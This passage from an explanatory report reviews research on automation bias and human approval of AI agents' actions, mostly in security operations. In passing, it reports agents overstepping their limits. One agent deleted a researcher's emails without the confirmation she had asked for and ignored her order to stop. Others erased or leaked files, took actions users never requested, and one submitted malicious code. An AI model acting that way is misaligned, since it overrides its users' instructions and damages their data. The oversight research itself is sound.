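Under time pressure, analysts have little time to check the AI's verdicts, and they spend it on what the AI flagged rather than on what it passed over. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate, judging half of the images under time pressure each time. Their estimates were better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing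 a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the reversals may just be normal variation between two judgements of the same image.

The experts also moved their estimates towards the AI's. A common measure of this is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

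An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. In a similar statistical model, the AI's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own, and its influence grew under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to give independent advice half the weight, so this much influence is not necessarily a mistake. It is harmful when experts give a bad estimate as much weight as a good one.

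Disagreeing with an AI also takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 US crowd workers checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Some had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this extra step made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment to illustrate how a preference for mental shortcuts contributes to automation bias.

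A SOC creates the same incentive if an analyst can accept the AI's verdict with one click but has to write a justification to overrule it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference. Analysts can make errors of omission without this incentive, because ignoring an event that triggered no alert takes no effort.

### Who follows wrong advice?

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance in the annotation experiment better than age, sex or any other demographic factor. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference.

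Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could then change their answer after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, where the picture always showed enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8% of the time when it was wrong, and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper also reports rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they include trials in which the AI was right.

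The cadets' training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have shown that. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public. The cadets also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from an AI that is sometimes wrong. The experiment measured only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to catch something the AI had failed to mention.

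Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, although their breakdown of the first group adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three tested experts on tasks from their own jobs and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that did not find the bias also tested experts on their own kind of work. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check. The pathology experiment fits this pattern, since the more experienced experts relied less on the AI.

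The phishing-triage trial fits only partly. The AI's wrong "malicious" verdicts hardly influenced the professional analysts, whose pay gave them a reason to be accurate. But they missed far more attacks when the AI had marked them harmless, partly because they were less willing to raise any alarm. Motivation therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the bonus that failed to help the annotators is further evidence against it. More likely, the analysts lacked the local knowledge that lets an expert contradict an AI, because they were outsiders to the company. In an ordinary SOC, an analyst may have that knowledge about the finance department's laptops but not about a newly acquired subsidiary.

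### Explanations raise confidence more reliably than accuracy

An explanation gives the reasons for a verdict, for example that a sender's domain is new or that a file resembles known malware. It could help an analyst see that the AI has relied on something irrelevant, but it could also make a wrong verdict more convincing. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to measure how often analysts catch wrong verdicts with and without explanations. Three studies with security staff are relevant to this debate, but none makes that comparison.

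*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Participants said they would accept an AI's output, even from a less accurate model, if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. During triage they wanted to see signs of attack and next steps, and had little use for graphs of how much each feature had contributed. One analyst reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases. These answers show what makes analysts confident, but not whether their confidence is justified, and their willingness to trade accuracy for a good explanation is a reason to worry that it isn't.

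Rastogi and colleagues propose explanations that adapt to an analyst's role and to the urgency of the alert. In their simulated SOC, analysts triaged ten alerts with basic explanations and with adaptive ones. With adaptive explanations, the reported average time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. The researchers do not say how many analysts took part or how they measured the match, so these numbers deserve little weight. The measure is also flawed because an analyst who fully trusts a model that is confident and wrong would count as a perfect match.

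Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured accuracy with four styles of explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify 16 alerts each, four with each style. The first style showed only the AI's confidence, as bars and colours. The second gave two or three sentences of reasoning. The third, called counterfactual, described what would have changed the verdict, such as the source address not being on a threat list. The fourth, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar and let the participant open the written reasoning.

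| Style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Participants changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasoning | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the hybrid and counterfactual styles than with the other two. Each percentage is based on 96 judgements, so the hybrid's lead over confidence alone is about 16 correct answers. Every participant always had some kind of explanation, so the results don't show whether any style works better than a verdict with no explanation. Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong, or how accurate people were when it was.

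The paper's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire and measures how much people trust the AI. Trust is well calibrated only if it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong, and an overall score can't show that difference. The paper also calls the hybrid's 23% of changed answers justified, but its definition includes any change after reading the explanation, for better or worse. Rajhans observed that novices tended to accept the written reasoning uncritically. That style was the fastest to read and produced more trust than showing confidence alone, so a SOC that judged explanations by speed and satisfaction might well choose it.

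At work, analysts may not open the explanations at all. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a new explanation tool added to a live malware-detection system used by a team of 11 analysts. The tool listed the ten features of each file that most influenced the classifier. The researchers logged the analysts' actions for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The analysts escalated 17 of 2,834 alerts for deeper investigation. They opened the old explanation in two of nine escalated cases and the new one in two of eight.

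Before the change, the analysts agreed with the classifier in all nine cases. Afterwards, they agreed in six of the seven cases where it gave a clear verdict. Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not improve accuracy, but their published figures record agreement, not whether the verdicts were right. The analysts also opened only four explanations, too few to show an effect in either direction. The researchers could not measure trust because only one analyst answered their questionnaire.

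The study is better evidence about why the analysts ignored the tool. The tool was in a separate program from the one where they recorded decisions, and some had missed the training session. More fundamentally, their job was to decide whether a file was malicious, and they could do that faster by checking the file and other records than by studying the reasoning of one detector among many. The people who maintained the model had more use for explanations because they had to find out why it made mistakes. They also said the display didn't show how confident the model was in its prediction.

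### Deciding before seeing the verdict

An analyst who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude from studies in other fields that people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view. Forming a view first can lead to better use of the AI and more accurate decisions. The cadets and the public also decided first, yet some still abandoned correct answers, so deciding first doesn't eliminate automation bias. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much deciding first reduces that bias. None of these findings comes from studies of security staff.

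People who decide first might also keep a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is misleading. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or about 520 rounds. The reported figure is based on 516 rounds, so it must include nearly all those in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who was already right and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

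Analysts who decide before seeing the AI's answer use up most of the time it was meant to save. One user of the university SOC's AI companion roughly halved her time per ticket, from an estimated 15 minutes. If she investigated every ticket herself before opening the draft, she would lose the whole saving. Doing this for a random one in ten would add about 45 seconds per ticket on average, plus the time to compare the two verdicts. It would also give the SOC a set of independent judgements for measuring the AI and training a handover rule. It is unknown whether the habit would make her more alert on the other tickets.

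### Evidence that is quick to check

The annotation experiment suggests that people correct more errors when correcting takes less work. In a SOC, that means linking each claim to its source. If an assistant writes that a laptop contacted a known malicious address, the analyst should be able to open the log entry and the threat report with one click. Analysts at the university SOC used their companion much more after its developers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. This suggests the screenshots made them more willing to use the tool, but nobody measured whether the analysts also caught more mistakes.

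Screenshots add little time and may even save some, since analysts no longer have to repeat a search to believe its result. But a screenshot can only confirm what the assistant found. It may accurately show that a user's login came from her home town, while the record of a second login from abroad is in a system the assistant never searched. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that tired people tend to look only at what the AI has highlighted, which leads to errors of omission. They recommend telling users what the AI can detect and what it is likely to miss. Rajhans similarly suggests a notice when, for example, the training data did not include a type of device. For an AI that investigates alerts, the equivalent would be a list of the logs it could not search. There is little evidence yet that either the notice or the list helps, and both take a few seconds to read on every alert.

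### Confidence displays that reflect the cost of errors

An analyst who sees that an alert has a 30% chance of being an attack may close it because 30% sounds low. Whether it is low depends on what each mistake costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display that recommends escalation when the probability reaches

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

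where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. If a missed attack costs ten times as much, t* is 1/11, or about 9%, so the display recommends escalating the alert at 30%. The same formula gives the 4.8% at which the system in the earlier cost example should switch from dismissing alerts to blocking. The method first calibrates the scores, so that about 30% of the alerts with a score of 30% really are attacks.

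Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated three displays with two types of classifier, logistic regression and a random forest, on the UNSW-NB15 dataset.

| What the simulated analyst sees and does | Logistic regression: missed attacks | False alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a label; escalates at 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated score; escalates at 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
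| Calibrated score and advice; escalates at 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The simulation included no people. It assumed that analysts who see an uncalibrated score wait until it reaches 70% before escalating an alert, and that those who receive the new advice always follow it. The results therefore show the effect of a lower threshold, not whether a display would persuade anyone to use it. If analysts always followed the advice, the software could apply the threshold without them. The display also marks alerts between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain and escalates them as a safeguard, but the 9% threshold already covers them. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners to test the display on people.

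Until then, the evidence from security staff is indirect. In Rajhans's experiment, the confidence display had the lowest accuracy of the four styles, but it did not relate the score to the consequences of errors. The cadets did respond to information about reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Reading a score takes only a moment, but the extra escalations take longer, since false alarms rose by 50 to 57% in the simulation and each one takes minutes to investigate.

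A designer could instead hide the AI's verdict whenever the model is unsure, a method called selective prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, this limited the harm from wrong advice but led to more false negatives. In a SOC, false negatives are missed attacks, the worst kind of error, so the method may increase them even as it reduces total errors.

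### Planted test cases with feedback

A SOC can also add known cases with wrong AI verdicts to the queue and tell analysts soon afterwards whether they caught them. This gives analysts practice that they lack because of low base rates. If the SOC planted one attack labelled "harmless" in the queue each day, the analyst who reviews 50 such labels a day would see a mistake every day instead of every 42 working days. The planted cases could also include attacks that the AI did not flag, provided that analysts review some unflagged events.

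None of these studies tested whether planted cases help people notice AI errors, among security staff or anyone else. The phishing trial used planted mistakes to measure analysts, not to train them. The aircraft experiment came closest, with five practice rounds that gave participants immediate feedback on whether they had identified the aircraft correctly. But those rounds included no AI advice, and every participant completed them, so their effect on automation bias is unknown.

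One planted case per 50 reviews adds about 2% to the analyst's work, or 15 minutes a day if she investigates it fully. Someone also has to prepare realistic cases. The SOC can then measure her vigilance, which it can't do with ordinary alerts. If she catches 30 of 40 planted attacks over two months, her detection rate is 75%, give or take about 13 percentage points. That estimate is precise enough to show that her approval is a weak safeguard, but not to detect a small improvement from one month to the next.

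Planted cases can also distort the behaviour they measure. They make attacks seem more common than they are, so analysts may raise more false alarms. If the cases look artificial, analysts may learn to recognise the tests instead of the attacks. The SOC must also stop a planted attack from triggering a real response and keep it out of the detector's training data, unless it wants to train the model on simulated attacks.

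## Can people judge whether an AI agent should act?

Unlike an alert, an approval prompt concerns something that has not happened yet. Suppose an AI agent investigating the laptop in the accounts department proposes to run a clean-up script on it. The language model writes the command, and the program that runs the agent checks it against permission rules, which can allow the command, refuse it or require a person's decision. If they require a decision, the program pauses and shows the command to the analyst, who accepts or refuses it. Often she can also accept all later commands of the same kind. The program then runs the command or reports her refusal to the model, and the model proposes its next step. A single task can take hundreds of steps.

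The analyst is in the loop in the strict sense, because the command doesn't run until she answers. But she has less evidence than in alert triage, where she can read the logs of an event that has already happened. Here she has to predict what the command will do and decide whether she wants it done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever the file contains. Even a harmless request can produce a prompt that is hard to read. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, the prompt displayed a chain of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched it for the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about that editing command. Accepting would have let the agent edit other files in the same way without asking.

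Research on how people answer such prompts covers software developers and ordinary computer users, not security staff. Developers probably read commands about as well as analysts do, but they rarely work while an intruder is in the system.

### How developers answer the prompts

Permission screens worked poorly long before AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and understood them poorly. In research on browser warnings, the way a warning was presented changed how people responded, and repeated exposure could reduce their attention. A phone app requests a fixed resource, such as the camera, but an agent composes a new command in the middle of a task, so the person has to work out what the command would do and whether it fits the task.

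Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people may not notice or admit it.

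About 77% of respondents looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than take other actions, but 62% would never give it sensitive data and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Saving attention for risky requests is sensible, but it works only if people can see the risk. Someone who skims for words like "delete" will approve a script that deletes files if it looks routine.

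Many researchers call the result approval fatigue: people stop scrutinising requests because there are too many. Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because an attentive user would approve just as many if 93% of the requests were harmless and useful. The rate at which people approve requests they should have refused would be more informative, but usage records don't contain it.

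Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, compared how the same developers review an agent's code and its actions. Of the 203 developers they surveyed, 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. The rates for single types of action were lower, ranging across all developers from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues add that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable. That reasoning hardly applies to letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files.

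The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported a test in 2026 in which a human maintainer of a software project rejected an agent's malicious code. The result is encouraging for code review, but it is weak evidence about whether people can judge an action before it happens. A code reviewer can reread and test finished code, while a person who approves an action has to predict its effects, often in the middle of other work.

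Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in code were also less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. They may be more careful people in general, and the survey can't show whether the habit of inspecting changes made a difference. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most respondents probably never find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

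Developers who knew about the dangers reported less caution. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported reviewing six of the seven types of action less closely than other developers did.

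Wu and colleagues offer four hypotheses for later research but test none of them. They expect people to review requests more closely and decide better when the prompt previews an action's effects. They expect developers who watch the agent and interrupt it to review requests less closely. They also expect everyone's scrutiny to decline as requests pile up in a session, an effect called approval fatigue that many designers already treat as established. Finally, they suspect that the demands of supervision lead developers to approve code they don't fully understand, rather than the reverse.

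### What reports of damage show

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm, such as an erased drive or a leaked password. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both). Most of the 105 reports therefore involved users who were not checking commands at all, rather than users who checked a dangerous command and misjudged it.

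These reports don't establish that approval fails about a third of the time, because people post about files they lost but rarely about commands they refused. The causes also overlap, with model mistakes contributing to 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218. The reports show how approval breaks down, but not whether a clearer prompt would have saved the files. To find that out, researchers need to test people on prompts where the right answer is already known.

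### Three designs in one experiment

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the user had requested.

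One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and sending the other ten to the person. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant could act, had to ask first or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

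| | Approve every action | Automated review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between the rules and automated review was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. More than half of the rules group joined in a later round of recruitment that filled only that group, so assignment was not fully random. Participants in the first, fully randomised round showed the same pattern, though only 16 of them had written rules.

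The rules failed mainly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which was understandable because they could not have known this in advance.

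It is less clear why they then approved so much. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so those who did see prompts were more permissive. But that can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreach actions in the group went ahead, even counting those the rules blocked, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. Writing rules might have given people a false sense of security, but they did not report feeling reliably more in control than the others.

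Some approvals of overreach were not mistakes. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 88% of the participants asked to approve every action accepted, and many users would welcome such a call. Without that item, this group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%. A better sign of error is that people contradicted their own stated preferences. Before the day began, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle sample actions. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned overreach that the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them.

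These prompts described each action in plain words, with the amount, recipient or data involved, so obscure commands can't explain why people approved the actions, though they might explain the approvals in the reports of file damage. Showing people the effect of an action may help, but it will not make them refuse everything they did not request.

The automated review had flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three that the tasks required. If the software had refused all ten, it would have blocked all the overreach, but the assistant would have completed only 73% of the required actions. With people deciding, the assistant completed 97% of the required actions but also carried out almost half of the overreach. The analysts in the phishing trial made similar mistakes, releasing some real attacks along with the false alarms.

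Filtering did not make people warier either. Seven of the ten prompts in the filtered group concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 when people were asked to approve every action. People in the filtered group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, but still approved slightly more. The prompts used the same neutral wording in all groups, so participants may not have realised that a prompt meant the reviewing model had doubts. The model's perfect record on seven scripted actions does not show how reliable it would be elsewhere. Yan cites another study in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's instructions were ambiguous.

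None of the designs saved much time. The rules cut the number of prompts by 39% compared with approving every action, but total time fell by only about 13 seconds, and the true difference could be anything from a decrease of 46 seconds to an increase of 21. Writing the rules took about 31 seconds, judging by the published totals. A user who kept the same rules for a second day would need about 98 seconds that day, compared with 142 for someone who approved every action, so the time saved could become worthwhile, although the protection would be no better.

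Approval could work better or worse in real use than in this experiment. Participants couldn't lose money or files, so they had little reason to be careful. But they saw at most 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Someone who approves hundreds of mostly harmless commands a day gets far less practice at refusing.

### Limits and supervision instead of approval

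Experienced users already seem to be moving from approving every step (in the loop) to supervising the agent and interrupting when needed (on the loop). Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have learned when an agent needs watching, or they may have to interrupt more because they let it do more. The records don't show which explanation is right, or whether the interruptions came in time.

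Supervision seems to catch wasted work more often than danger. In the developer survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting also works only if the agent stops. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An approval prompt is safer because the software enforces the pause, whereas her instruction was only text for the model to follow.

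The case for replacing most prompts therefore rests on software-enforced limits and the ability to undo the agent's actions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files it created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier state. The user reviews the combined changes at the end. This makes her decision more like code review, because she can see the effects instead of having to guess them from the commands.

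The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 ordinary-looking tasks with hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut average interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

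No people took part in these tests. In the three remaining tasks, the result depends on a user spotting a change that the agent has already judged harmless, and automation bias makes people miss this kind of error. A hurried user can also treat the final review as one more prompt and accept it without reading. Still, she can take her time, because the agent has finished and her original files are untouched.

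### Actions that nobody can undo

A user can restore a deleted file from a copy, but she cannot undo a payment or make someone forget a password. Among the damage reports that mention recovery, 40% describe a loss that was at least partly permanent. YoloFS therefore still asks before an agent reads a file in a protected place. It has no control over emails, payments or other actions outside the file system.

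In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the broader case for keeping people in these decisions. Developers build agents to handle situations they did not plan for, so nobody can list or test every action beforehand, and someone has to judge while the agent is running. But a stream of prompts wears out the overseer's attention, and long reliance on AI weakens the skills she needs for the job. They conclude that designers should keep the overseer but change her work. They suggest setting limits within which the agent acts alone, grouping related actions for review, and requiring explicit verification before consequential steps. At those steps, the agent might offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

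They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, approvals from tired users would reward confident plans that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened. Much of its evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Nobody has tested its proposed measures together on people who supervise agents.

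The two positions are closer than they sound. Hardly anyone wants a person to approve every file an agent reads, and Zhong and colleagues also want a decision before an irreversible access. The real disagreement is over how many actions deserve a prompt, and a simple calculation helps. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the person refuses, D the damage and c the cost of asking. Leaving aside useful actions that she wrongly refuses, a prompt is worthwhile when

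p × d × D > c

Suppose a person takes eight seconds to answer a prompt and refuses 60% of harmful actions, roughly the figures for people in Yan's experiment who were asked to approve every action. If restoring a file takes ten minutes, asking her saves time on average only when more than 2.2% of such actions are harmful. If the file has no backup and takes 40 hours to recreate, the threshold is 0.009%, or about one in 11,000. If fatigue reduces her refusals to 10% of harmful actions, the thresholds rise to 13% and 0.06%. Asking even a tired person is therefore worthwhile when the loss would be permanent, but most prompts about reversible actions take more time than they save. They may also tire her enough that she misses the important ones.

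A person's decision is still an unreliable safeguard. In one of the experiment's overreach actions, the agent tried to permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 35% of the people asked to approve every action allowed it. The approval prompt stopped most of the deletions, but a firm that must not lose a record should forbid the agent to delete it or keep a copy where the agent can't reach it.

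Asking only about irreversible actions also requires software that recognises them. In Yan's prototype, a language model read the descriptions of an agent's tools and sorted the tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, the prototype let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A tool's description also can't show whether a backup exists. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings when she can't.

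Some practitioners go further and keep such actions for themselves. One interviewee makes an agent explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand. Nobody has measured whether this prevents mistakes, but it requires the person to find the file and see what is in it. In a SOC, an analyst could do the same with the few irreversible steps, such as wiping a laptop that may hold the only evidence of how an intruder got in.

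## How much of the outcome is the person responsible for?

When an analyst wipes a laptop by hand and destroys evidence, it is clear who did it. But if she approved the wipe because an AI agent recommended it, her colleagues may disagree about how much of the loss is her fault, partly because they mean different things by "responsible". *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) separates role, causal, moral and legal responsibility.

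Suppose an AI system flags a login to a payroll clerk's account as a break-in and recommends blocking the account. The firm requires an analyst to approve every block. She can see where the login came from, but her tools don't show the clerk's travel calendar, so she approves. The login was the clerk's own, made on a business trip. With his account blocked, he can't release the month's wages, and 300 colleagues are paid late.

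| Kind of responsibility | What it means | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The duties that come with a person's job, for which she must answer to others | The analyst has it, because the firm made her the approver |
| Causal | How much a person's own input determined the outcome | Low for the analyst, if she had no evidence of her own and approves nearly every block |
| Moral | Whether a person deserves blame or praise | Low for the analyst, higher for a manager who knew about the missing calendar and did nothing |
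| Legal | Whether the law makes someone pay or punishes them | Depends on statutes and contracts, and may fall on a company even if no employee deserves blame |

Changing the story slightly changes some of these answers but not others. If the calendar was one click away and the analyst didn't open it, her role is the same but she deserves more blame. If her manager had told her never to delay a block, she deserves less blame. Douer and Meyer call that situation a responsibility-authority double bind, in which someone has the duty to control an outcome but lacks the power to do it. Tier 1 analysts are in the same position when they must answer for intrusions they have no authority to stop.

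### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility by how well an observer could predict the outcome from the automation alone. Let Z be the outcome, such as whether the account ends up blocked. The automation's variables are the information it acquired (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of that information (Yₐ) and the action it selected (Yₛ). The person's responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

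H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each possible outcome. An outcome that could go either way with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for an observer who knows everything the automation measured, concluded and selected. The model attributes all of that remainder to the person. A score of 0 means that the automation's variables settle the outcome, and a score of 1 means that they reveal nothing about it.

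When the system only gives a verdict Y and the person always makes the final choice, the formula shrinks to H(Z | Y) / H(Z). Suppose that half of all suspicious accounts end up blocked and half stay open, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The analyst reverses 5% of the AI's verdicts, equally often in both directions. An observer who knows the verdict can then predict the outcome with 95% certainty, which leaves an uncertainty of

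−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

Her responsibility is therefore 0.29. If she reverses only 1% of verdicts, it falls to 0.08. The score is higher than the share of verdicts she reverses because the observer doesn't know which ones she will reverse, so even rare reversals make every outcome a little less certain.

The formula doesn't distinguish good reversals from bad ones. An analyst who ignores the AI and flips a coin scores 1, because the AI's verdict no longer helps predict the outcome. An analyst who reverses every verdict scores 0, because the verdict still predicts the outcome perfectly.

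Real analysts' decisions show the same problem. In the phishing trial described earlier, the published rates for analysts who saw the AI agent's verdicts give a score of about 0.74, yet the agent alone would have done slightly better. At the university SOC, where analysts often knew something their AI companion couldn't look up, the published counts give a score of about 0.56. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but a higher score doesn't mean the person added more value.

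Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their own calculations by assuming a rational person who knows how reliable the automation is and makes the best use of her own evidence, so she reverses the automation's verdict only for a good reason. They applied the model to an autonomous weapon that identifies targets but involves a human operator in each attack. The results depend mainly on how well the operator and the weapon can each tell targets from harmless objects, measured by d′, the statistic used above to compare the groups in the phishing trial.

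| Ability of the automation compared with the person's | Responsibility of a rational person |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 1 |
| Equal, both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than three times | Close to 0 |

These values assume that the person and the automation's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. When they disagree strongly, the person relies less on the automation. If the automation is three times as able as the operator, the operator's score rises from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 once her threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the automation's. In a SOC, an analyst who fears missed attacks far more than the vendor did would likewise have more influence on the outcome, even if the vendor's model is better at spotting attacks.

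Douer and Meyer conclude that when the automation is much better than the operator, a rational operator follows it and determines almost nothing, even if she has all the authority she needs. Putting a human in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee that she has much influence on the outcome. They also find that an operator who must authorise each attack can have the same responsibility score as one who can only abort it, because both receive the same information. They acknowledge that this result leaves out time. An analyst on the loop who reads about a block an hour later has much less influence than one whose approval the software waits for.

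The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't settle who caused one particular outcome. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an older model, counterfactual pivotality, that judges single events. It gives a person a responsibility of

1 / (N + 1)

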